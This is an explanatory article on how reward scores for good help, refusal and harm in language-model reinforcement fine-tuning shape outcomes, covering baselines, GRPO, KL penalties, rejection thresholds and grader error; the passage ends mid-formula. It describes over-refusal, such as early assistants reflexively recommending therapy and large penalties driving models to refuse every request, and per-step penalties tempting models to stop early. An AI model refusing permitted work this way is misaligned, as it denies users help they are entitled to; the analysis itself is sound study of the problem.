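# Zero or negative scores for harmful outputs in language-model training

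## Rewards, baselines and three kinds of output

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training that comes after the model has learned to continue text. The model answers a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers use this stage to improve models at mathematics and programming, to make them helpful to users, and to stop them from assisting with harm.

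The designer of such a reward can give harmful answers zero, the same score as useless answers, or a negative score. This choice changes the trained model in some training set-ups but not in others.

### From prompt to update

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The model, called the "policy", generates one or more outputs for each prompt. It samples each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question.

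Next comes the score. For mathematics and code a program can compute it, by comparing the final answer with a key or by running tests. Helpfulness and harm have no answer key, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model or preference model, on human comparisons: people see two answers to a prompt and choose one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects those choices to scores:

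$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the score, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) lets the underlying reward run from 0 to 1, but subtracting 1 from every reward, for a range of −1 to 0, would predict the same choices. A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural zero point, and a score of zero has a meaning only if the designer defines one.

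The raw score does not go straight into the update. The algorithm first subtracts a number b, roughly the score that the model's outputs to this prompt earn on average, and the remainder is the advantage, A = r − b. The update then follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, J for the average reward that training is meant to raise, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to output y after prompt x. Moving the weights along the gradient of the logarithm of this probability makes y more likely. As Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a positive factor in front of the gradient makes the output more likely and a negative factor makes it less likely. The direction of the change therefore depends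 on the sign of the advantage, which can differ from the sign of the reward. For example, an output with a reward of zero becomes less likely whenever the baseline b is above zero.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they get b. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a variant of which trained the first ChatGPT by Lambert's account, uses a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The algorithm samples G outputs to the same prompt and compares each with its group:

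$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group mean serves as b. Dividing by the standard deviation is an extra step that puts groups with closely spaced scores and groups with widely spread scores on the same scale. When scores are given only to whole outputs, every token of an output receives the same A_i. If all outputs in a group get the same score, none is above or below the mean, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds regardless of how many of the outputs were wrong.

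After computing the advantages, the algorithm takes a small step along the gradient, and the updated model generates new outputs for the next batch. PPO and GRPO also clip the objective, which removes the incentive to change an output's probability by a large amount based on a single batch.

The last component is the KL anchor. A model that does nothing except chase its score will drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore often charge it for moving away from where it started. In the form that *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives, training maximises

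$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π_ref is the starting model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence takes the trained model's own outputs and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they are under the trained model than under the starting model. It is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets the price of drift, and in practice the price is often low. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* 0.001, and in the latter DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the anchor followed the ship. Lambert reports that many pipelines for training reasoning have switched the term off entirely.

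PPO-style training for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO includes it in the objective as a separate term. In PPO, the reward used to compute the advantage therefore differs slightly from the score the designer assigned, so an output that scored zero will, on average, have a reward slightly below zero.

### One request, three outputs

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of rats in a shed. One answer recommends snap traps, tells the user to seal the gaps and store feed in metal bins, and explains when to call a professional. Another says only "I can't help with that." A third explains how to make a poisonous gas from household chemicals, which might kill people nearby as well as the rats. The same model can produce all three answers if it is sampled repeatedly on this prompt, and training changes how often each appears.

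The three kinds of output are good help, refusal and harm. "Refusal" here means any useless answer, including a vague or off-topic reply that doesn't help the user, or "I don't know" in reply to a factual question.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 supplied the numbers. When the same information was requested in more suspicious wording, o3 gave only a one-line apology, which is a bare refusal. GPT-5 received the original wording and gave a constructive refusal: it withheld the numbers, explained why, pointed to the fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for vendors. Whether o3's full answer was harmful or helpful depends partly on who was asking, and the prompt does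 not settle the question. Scores depend on how outputs are labelled, so a grader that mislabels them will do damage wherever the designer sets zero.

The practice of judging harm apart from unhelpfulness goes back to the early 2020s. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes two separate sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The core dataset held about 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harm. The two kinds of judgement conflicted so strongly that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A detailed answer to a dangerous question,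 for example, may be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Preference models trained on both datasets together handled both kinds of judgement.

Many assistants trained early in that project still gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the data. A reply like "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and probably enough to score very well on the provoking prompts. The data also contained little information about sophisticated replies to harmful requests, because the crowdworkers had picked the worse answer each time. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, which is an early case of over-refusal, where a model refuses requests it could have answered safely.

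A footnote in the same paper discusses a question related to the choice between zero and negative scores. Bai and colleagues saw no good reason to use the preference score itself as the reward, and expected that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might be better, to improve the worst outputs. They did not try this, for simplicity.

Later work kept this split. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, started with a model trained only on helpfulness feedback and then added harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* uses one reward model for helpfulness, trained on pairs of answers, and another for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". A comparison only ranks one answer above another, but an "unsafe" label applies to a single answer, so a designer can give it any score, including zero or a negative number.

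### Two ways to score them

The triples below give the scores for good help, refusal and harm, in that order. A zero-floor reward is (1, 0, 0), which gives harm and refusal the same lowest score. A signed reward is (1, 0, −λ), where the penalty λ is how far harm scores below refusal. One harmful output cancels one helpful output when λ = 1, and ten when λ = 10.

Both schemes give refusal a score of zero. One argument for this is that a model that refuses everything is easy to make safe but has zero utility, as OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes. A published scheme can match one of the two without using exactly these numbers. For example, the reward that Yuan and colleagues describe multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a severe violation gets zero however helpful it is.

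We can illustrate the difference by computing the group-relative advantages under each scheme, with λ = 1, for four outputs to the rat question. One output gives good help, two are refusals and one is harmful.

| Output | Zero-floor score | Advantage | Signed score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good help | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
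| Harm | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.41 |

A score of zero is below the group mean of 0.25, so the update still pushes against the harmful output. But it pushes exactly as hard against the refusals. Under the signed reward, the push against the harmful output is about two and a half times as strong, and the refusals get no direct push because their score equals the mean.

Now suppose the group contains three refusals, one harmful output and no good help. This may well happen when the request is plainly malicious or when the model seldom finds a good answer. Under the zero-floor reward, all four outputs score zero and every advantage is zero, so the update does nothing to discourage the harmful output. Under the signed reward, the harmful output gets −1.73 and each refusal +0.58, so the model becomes more likely to refuse.

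Under (1, 0, 0), an attempt never scores worse than a refusal, so training favours the attempt even when harm is far more likely than good help. Under (1, 0, −λ), a refusal scores better on average once the risk of harm is high enough. The drawback of this signed reward is that a large λ can make that threshold quite low. If λ is too high, the assistant goes back to answering every complaint by recommending therapy.

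### What "baseline" refers to

The word "baseline" has at least three meanings in this literature, and switching between them leads to errors in arguments about negative scores.

In discussions of harm, "baseline" often means the neutral output against which the designer measures harm, usually a refusal. The designer chooses it by judging what counts as making things worse, and its score stays at zero during training.

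The policy-gradient baseline is the number b that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Nobody chooses its value. In GRPO it is the group average, which *DeepSeekMath* calls "the baseline", and it rises as the model's outputs improve. In the zero-floor columns of the table it is 0.25, so the update discourages refusals that the designer regarded as neutral. Subtracting b steadies the updates, which are noisy because each uses only a handful of samples. Lambert notes that the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the output being scored. This is also why adding a constant to every score often makes no difference. The guarantee does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is a separate operation.

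"Baseline" can also mean the starting model (π_ref in the KL anchor) or, more loosely, any model used for comparison. The "baselines" in OpenAI's plot of safety against usefulness, for example, are models trained in other ways. The starting model matters for scoring because it determines how often each kind of output appears in the early groups. If it already refuses nearly every dangerous request, the algorithm has few harmful outputs to score, and the size of λ has little effect. Clipping in PPO and GRPO compares the current policy with a different model, the slightly older copy of the policy that generated the current batch.

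"Below the baseline" can therefore mean worse than a refusal, worse than the model's average output to that prompt, or worse than the model was before training. These comparisons can give different results when some harmful outputs score lower than others. If two outputs to a prompt score −1 and −3, their average is −2, and the update makes the first one more likely, although it is worse than a refusal.

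## When the position of zero changes training

In the standard theory of reinforcement fine-tuning, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the trained model. The zero-floor triple (1, 0, 0) should train the same model as (0, −1, −1), in which no output earns a positive score, or as (101, 100, 100). But several common training set-ups break the theory's conditions, and in those set-ups the position of zero affects training.

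### Where a constant cancels

The KL anchor gives the clearest case. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each output's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the products and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels. It can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) concludes that if the rewards have a lower bound, a developer can subtract it from all of them and work with nonnegative numbers without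 losing anything.

The expected policy gradient does not change either. The constant contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=c\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the weights are. This result needs outputs that come from the current policy, and it describes an average over many samples. Either condition can fail in practice.

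Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt also leaves Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that the constant may again differ from prompt to prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a harmful answer to one prompt scores below a refusal of another.

### One scheme in two notations

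Scale matters a little more than shift. The anchored optimum depends on r/β, so doubling every reward has no effect if β doubles too. The triple (1, 0.5, 0) gives a refusal 0.5 and harm the floor score of zero. Doubling it gives (2, 1, 0), and then subtracting 1 gives (1, 0, −1), the signed reward with λ = 1.

The table applies the formula to a prompt that the starting model answers with good help 20% of the time, a refusal 50% of the time and a harmful output 30% of the time. The values of β are much higher than developers normally use, to keep all three outputs visible.

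| Scores | β | Good help | Refusal | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The first two rows agree exactly. In the third, the developer has changed the notation without adjusting β. This halves the gaps between scores, so the same anchor holds the model closer to its start. In the last row, harm and refusal have equal scores, so their ratio stays at 3 to 5, as before training, whatever the value of β. A zero-floor reward can reduce harm at the optimum only by making good help more common, so it does little to reduce harm on a prompt where the model almost never produces good help.

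Any triple with good help above refusal converts to the signed form by

$$\lambda=\frac{s_{\text{refusal}}-s_{\text{harm}}}{s_{\text{help}}-s_{\text{refusal}}}$$

where s is the score of each kind of output. The triple (1, 0.9, 0) has no negative number in it but implies a penalty of 9, which is severe. For (1, 0.1, 0) the penalty is only 0.11. So the minus sign itself is irrelevant here. What counts is the gap between refusal and harm relative to the gap between good help and refusal, and this ratio also decides how risky a request must be before refusing it pays.

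In a plain policy gradient with no KL penalty, doubling the scores doubles the step, much as doubling the learning rate would. Group-relative training divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group, which cancels the doubling, so β, the weight on the KL penalty, should stay the same.

### Updates from raw scores

REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm from which most current methods descend, has allowed for a baseline from the start. Lambert explains that the baseline is the "Offset Reinforcement" in the acronym. For language models, *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends using the average of all rewards seen so far in training as the baseline. Without a baseline, the raw score multiplies the gradient, so an output with a score of zero causes no update.

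*Limite 1B* (2026) shows that if correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and there is no baseline, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient. The gradient then points in the same direction as in ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers alone.

The four outputs to the rat question are again one good helpful answer, two refusals and one harmful answer. With scores of (1, 0, 0) and no baseline, only the helpful answer contributes to the update, so harmful answers become rarer only to the extent that good help replaces them. With (1, 0, −1), the update also pushes the harmful answer down, as hard as it pushes the helpful one up. With (0, −1, −1), which is the first triple minus one, the update pushes down the two refusals and the harmful answer, and the helpful answer contributes nothing. The first and third triples have the same expected gradient, but their individual updates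 are very different.

Shifting the scores may be enough to ruin a training run. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) repeats an experiment on LLaMA and Qwen models with scores of −1 and 0 in place of 0 and 1. The training curves fluctuated heavily and stayed near −1, the score for failure, and performance on new problems mostly declined. Subtracting a group mean would have cancelled the shift exactly, so the failure suggests that the update used raw scores or that some other part of the set-up depended on their sign. Without a baseline, a correct answer scored 0 contributes nothing directly to the update, and a model that is usually wrong becomes less likely to repeat its answers without any indication of what to write instead.

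### Same average, different outcomes

Shifting all scores up by one has the same effect as lowering a fixed baseline by one, so research on baselines also applies to the position of zero. In the textbook view, a baseline only reduces noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested this view in *Beyond variance reduction* using bandits, which are problems with a few fixed actions that each give a reward. A bandit resembles a single prompt with a few possible answers.

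The simplest case that Chung and colleagues study has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the advantages are 2 and 1, both positive, so the update reinforces whichever action the learner tries. An early run of bad draws makes the bad action more probable, which leads to more bad draws. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the share that settled on the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They also proved that for any fixed negative baseline, this algorithm has some chance of choosing the worse action forever. They call this behaviour "committal". With a high baseline, most advantages are negative, so the learner usually becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took. It takes longer to settle but seldom gets stuck.

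Chung and colleagues tested a second bandit, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, in which the learner started out choosing the worst action about 88% of the time and the best less than 1%. They compared two baselines, one half a point above the noise-minimising value and one half a point below it, which give equally noisy gradients. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one ended at the 0.7 action, so noise cannot explain the difference. Some runs with the noise-minimising baseline also failed to reach the best action. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards is safe here because every draw then raises the probability of the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up, concludes that a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward helps by making updates less aggressive, and that the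 noise stays unbounded with or without it.

These experiments mostly use the natural policy gradient, which takes very large steps when it samples a rare action. Chung and colleagues proved that the two-action learner eventually recovers with the ordinary gradient, although in practice it could remain stuck for a long time. Language models are also very different from two-action bandits, and averaging each update over many outputs reduces the effect of unlucky samples. The percentages therefore don't apply to language models, but the mechanism probably does. Scores of (2, 1, 1) with no baseline would make a harmful output more likely whenever the model sampled it.

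Group-relative training avoids this problem because adding a constant to every score raises the group mean by the same amount. Each advantage therefore stays the same in every batch, not only on average.

### Reused and selected outputs

Developers often don't discard a batch after one update, and in large systems a separate process may generate outputs with a slightly older copy of the model. The outputs then come from a different policy, μ, and the constant no longer averages to zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, work out what it does instead. A baseline of c adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

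$$-c\;\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

A negative c pulls the model towards the policy that produced the old outputs, and a positive c pushes it away. Raising every score has the same effect as lowering c. In this setting, scores of (2, 1, 1) train the model partly to imitate its own earlier outputs, including the harmful ones.

Le Roux and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, on stored answers to school mathematics problems, with +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. A baseline of c changes the weights of the two kinds of answer to 1 − c and 1 + c. If a fraction p of the answers is correct, the correct ones then have an effective share of

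$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

For example, if half the answers are correct and the baseline c is 0.8, the effective share of correct answers is 10%. The experiments varied c on two datasets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%. Test accuracy peaked on both at an effective share of roughly 10–20%. Using the mean reward as the baseline, as is usual, would give the balanced dataset an effective share of 50%, well above the best range. These results are for the paper's own algorithm, which limits the push against wrong answers that the model has already become unlikely to give. A model trained using plain REINFORCE with the same ±1 scores improved at first, then collapsed and produced mostly unusable text.

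Shifting all the scores can't produce this effect when an algorithm subtracts the group mean, so some researchers shift the baseline instead. With 0/1 scores and a fixed offset δ added to the mean, a success gets an advantage of 1 − p − δ and a failure gets −(p + δ), where p is the group's success rate (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026). At p = 0.2, an offset of −0.1 changes these advantages from 0.8 and −0.2 to 0.9 and −0.1, which halves the push against failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term for imitating the older policy's responses, which agrees with what Le Roux and colleagues found. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the same offset as a form of pessimism about rewards that the stored data can't confirm. Both interpretations apply to old samples, since a fixed offset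 has no effect on the expected gradient when the samples are fresh.

The mean reward can also be the wrong baseline when a developer deliberately collects bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes an early attempt that sampled from a second distribution aimed at low-reward text and used the samples' average reward as the baseline. Moderately bad outputs scored above this average, so the model soon learned to produce them. A higher baseline solved the problem. One suitable value was the expected reward of the model's ordinary outputs, since nearly all the deliberately bad samples score below it.

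### Filters and floors

Some methods skip the gradient weighting and fine-tune the model on its own good outputs. Le Roux and colleagues name STaR and ReST as examples. If the filter keeps every output that scores above zero and discards the rest, the position of zero determines which outputs the model trains on.

The two equivalent triples give different results here. The triple (1, 0, −1) keeps only the good help from the four rat outputs, while (1, 0.5, 0) also keeps the two refusals. If the fine-tuning weights each output by its score, those refusals make up half the total weight. When a group contains no good help, the first triple leaves nothing to train on, and the second trains the model to refuse. The size of the penalty has no effect, because harmful outputs are discarded whether they score −10, −1 or 0.

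Le Roux and colleagues found that training only on correct answers was stable, but accuracy on the school problems was substantially lower than their algorithm reached when it also trained on wrong answers. Subtracting a baseline of −1 from scores of ±1 discards the same information, because correct answers then score 2 and wrong answers score 0.

Clipping causes a similar loss that is harder to notice. If the training code raises every negative score to zero, perhaps because a later step expects nonnegative rewards, the signed rewards (1, 0, −10) become (1, 0, 0) and the penalty disappears. With a floor of −1, a penalty of 10 becomes a penalty of 1. Subtracting the lowest possible score from every score also makes the rewards nonnegative, but it preserves the gaps between them, giving (11, 10, 0).

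### Tasks that can end early

So far each output has received one score. If the model instead receives a score at every step, adding a constant c to each score adds cT to the total for an output with T steps. Because T varies between outputs, the shift is not uniform and can change which behaviour is best.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied the problem in imitation learning for simulated robots. A second network, the discriminator, scores how closely each step resembles an expert's, and this score is converted into the reward. One common formula produces only positive rewards, and another produces only negative rewards. The reward is zero by default after the task ends, so ending the task gives up future positive rewards under the first formula and avoids future negative rewards under the second.

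*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) gives an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, receiving rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. With a discount of 1% per step, the total is 0.77. A learner that reaches the second state, goes back to the first and then repeats the expert's route receives nothing for the backward step but gets the 0.30 twice, so its total is higher than the expert's, at about 1.06. The paper calls this "survival bias" and argues that it arises even with an ideal discriminator that rewards only expert actions.

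The sign of a reward can matter more than its content. Kostrikov and colleagues rewarded a simulated one-legged hopping robot using an untrained discriminator, which gave the same positive reward for every step. The robot learned to stay upright well enough to reach about a third of the expert's score, without any information about the expert. On two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. They fixed this by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that stopping has a learned value instead of a default of zero.

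Language models usually receive a single score at the end, so they can't reduce a penalty by stopping early. This can change when a developer penalizes each token or scores each action of an agent. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that with a penalty per step, a model may stop before it has solved the problem. Suppose a model loses 0.1 for every step and gains 1 for a correct solution, which takes 20 steps. Its total is −1 if it finishes but only −0.1 if it gives up after one step. A safety score for each action would create the same incentive if most ordinary actions scored slightly below zero.

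### Answer length in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues' main argument concerns a less obvious effect, which occurs with a single score at the end. PPO's score-predicting network, called the value network, makes a new prediction at each point in the answer. The last token's advantage is R, the actual score minus the network's last prediction. Earlier tokens receive a share of R that shrinks by a decay factor d per token, typically 0.95, plus small corrections for changes in the prediction. Over an answer of T tokens, the average advantage is then roughly

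$$\frac{R}{T(1-d)}$$

Suppose a wrong answer scores −0.5 and the value network predicts zero. The average advantage is −0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and −0.01 for one of 1,000. PPO minimises the negative of this average, so the longer wrong answer has the lower loss. For a positive score, the shorter answer has the lower loss. With d = 1, every token gets the full score and the leading term no longer depends on length, but errors in the value network then accumulate with length and destabilise training.

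The argument assumes that R has the same sign as the score. Fatemi and colleagues justify this by noting that the value network initially predicts roughly zero, and that a penalty on changing its predictions keeps them between zero and the true value. If the network predicted −0.5 exactly, R would be zero and the effect would disappear. The position of zero matters because the network's predictions start there and are slow to reach the true value. Adding 0.5 to every score would remove the effect for these wrong answers.

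To test the idea, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. A correct answer in the required box scored +1, a wrong boxed answer −0.5 and an answer with no box −1, so the score here was always −0.5. During training, answers grew longer and the loss fell. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives any long wrong answer a small loss, whatever made it long. A more direct explanation is that the last tokens, including the one that ends the text, get nearly the full −0.5, while a token 100 places earlier gets less than 1% of it. The update therefore makes the model less likely to stop at the point where it stopped before.

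After the same model trained on eight problems of a kind it could at least sometimes solve, the average length of its answers across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, entirely because of gains on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks dropped by one to three points.

GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems. With a score of 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, every advantage was zero, so only the KL anchor still influenced training, and answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Scoring wrong answers −0.5 instead of 0 would also have made every advantage zero. On problems that the model sometimes solved, both algorithms shortened answers as accuracy improved, although the GRPO runs used no negative scores. Under GRPO, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage whenever another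 answer in its group is right, and Fatemi and colleagues show that this alone lowers the probability of stopping.

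## How the size of the penalty decides when a model refuses

A model often cannot be sure whether its answer to a request will help or harm. The prompt may leave out something that matters, as with the pyrotechnic charge, where the harm depended on who was asking. The model may also lack knowledge, so the dose it gives for a medicine could be right or dangerously wrong. Let p be the probability that the best answer the model can write will cause harm. For the rat question, p is close to zero because snap traps are safe advice whoever asks, so refusal is not the better choice whatever the size of the penalty. The size matters for requests where some risk remains.

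### The break-even risk

Good help scores 1, a refusal scores r and harm scores −λ. If every answer either helps or harms, answering earns on average

$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-\lambda)=1-p(1+\lambda)$$

Answering beats refusing when this is greater than r, which means

$$p<\frac{1-r}{1+\lambda}$$

| Good help, refusal, harm | Answering pays if the risk of harm is below |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 100% |
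| (1, 0, −1) | 50% |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 50% |
| (1, 0, −9) | 10% |
| (1, 0.5, −9) | 5% |
| (1, 0, −99) | 1% |

Under the zero-floor reward in the first row, answering still has an average reward of 0.01 at a 99% risk of harm, while refusing has a reward of 0. The second and third rows are one scheme in two notations, so they have the same threshold, meaning the risk of harm above which refusing has the higher average reward. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 halves the threshold to 50%, but lowering it to 10% takes a penalty of 9, and lowering it to 1% takes a penalty of 99.

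On average, refusing ten requests that each carry a 10% risk prevents one harmful answer and gives up nine helpful ones. These balance at λ = 9, which matches the 10% row.

If answers that neither help nor harm score zero, as refusals do, answering has a higher expected score than refusing when help is more than λ times as likely as harm. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of helping, a 65% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of doing harm. At λ = 9 its expected score is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, so refusing is better, even though the risk of harm is half the 10% threshold in the table. A weak model, whose answers help less often, should therefore refuse more often than a strong one under the same scores, even if its answers are no more dangerous.

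### Chow's rule and cost-sensitive decisions

The threshold is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system that can either classify an input or decline to. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in its modern form, where the penalty is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. The best classifier rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 − c, so the risk of error is at least c.

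Multiplying these costs by 1 + λ and subtracting the result from 1 turns them into scores. A correct classification scores 1, a wrong one −λ, and a rejection 1 − c(1 + λ). Setting the rejection score equal to r gives c = (1 − r)/(1 + λ), so the break-even risk is Chow's rejection cost.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, apply the rule to factual questions. They score a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A rational agent answers when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% at λ = 9. They also prove that, under some conditions, a model trained by gradient steps can end up far from this threshold.

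A model doesn't need precise risk estimates to follow the rule. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where a classifier only has to determine whether the probability of its answer is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96. They use this to build a classifier that learns which side of the threshold an input falls on without estimating the probabilities. For a chat model, this means that errors in judging risk matter mainly near the threshold.

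*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the more general problem of choosing between two actions when one mistake is worse than the other. The best choice can be to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, an assistant may sensibly refuse a request that is probably innocent.

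Elkan's tables also let the value of one action depend on the facts, so refusing a dangerous request can score differently from refusing a harmless one. Call these scores r_d and r_s. The break-even risk becomes

$$\frac{1-r_s}{(1-r_s)+(r_d+\lambda)}$$

If a grader gives 1 for refusing a dangerous request, and 0 both for harm and for refusing a harmless request, the threshold is 50%. No score is negative, but the model still has a reason to refuse. Adding one point for a correct refusal changes this threshold as much as adding one point to the penalty for harm.

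Changing the mix of training examples can have the same effect as raising the penalty. Elkan proves a formula for moving a classifier's threshold by changing the number of examples of one class. To move the threshold from a 50% to a 10% risk of harm, a developer can include every harmful example nine times. Suppose a model cannot tell apart 100 requests, of which 10 would lead to harm. Including those 10 nine times each gives 90 harmful and 90 harmless requests. The risk is then 50%, which is the break-even point for λ = 1. With the original 100 requests, break-even would require λ = 9. A training set with many provocations can therefore make a model as cautious as a large λ would. This is consistent with early Anthropic assistants becoming less evasive when the share of helpfulness prompts rose.

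Elkan advises against rebalancing for the methods he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, because it has little effect on what they learn. He recommends training on the unaltered data and then applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far every harmful answer has received −λ and every good one 1. In practice a grader sometimes flags a safe answer as harmful. If it does this to a fraction f of safe, helpful answers, such an answer is worth on average

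$$(1-f)-f\lambda=1-f(1+\lambda)$$

At λ = 9 and f = 10%, this is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so a perfectly safe answer is worth no more than a refusal. At f = 5%, the same answer is worth 0.5.

| Safe answers wrongly flagged | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −4 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | −9 |

When refusals score zero, the penalty λ must stay below 1/f − 1 to be useful, where f is the share of safe answers that the grader wrongly flags. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, the penalty must be less than 19. At 19 or above, the model can do no better than refuse every request, including those with no risk.

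A grader's failure to catch harmful answers matters most when the lowest possible reward is zero. Suppose the grader misses a fraction m of harmful answers and gives each of these the full point for good help. If the harmful answers it catches score zero, a harmful answer earns m on average, which beats a refusal's score of zero whenever the grader misses any. If the ones it catches score −λ instead, with λ = 9 and m = 10%, a harmful answer earns 0.1 − 8.1 = −8 on average, and the grader would have to miss 90% of harmful answers before they scored as well as refusals.

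Both mistakes fit into one rule. What the model's score depends on is the probability of a flag, which is

$$f+p(1-f-m)$$

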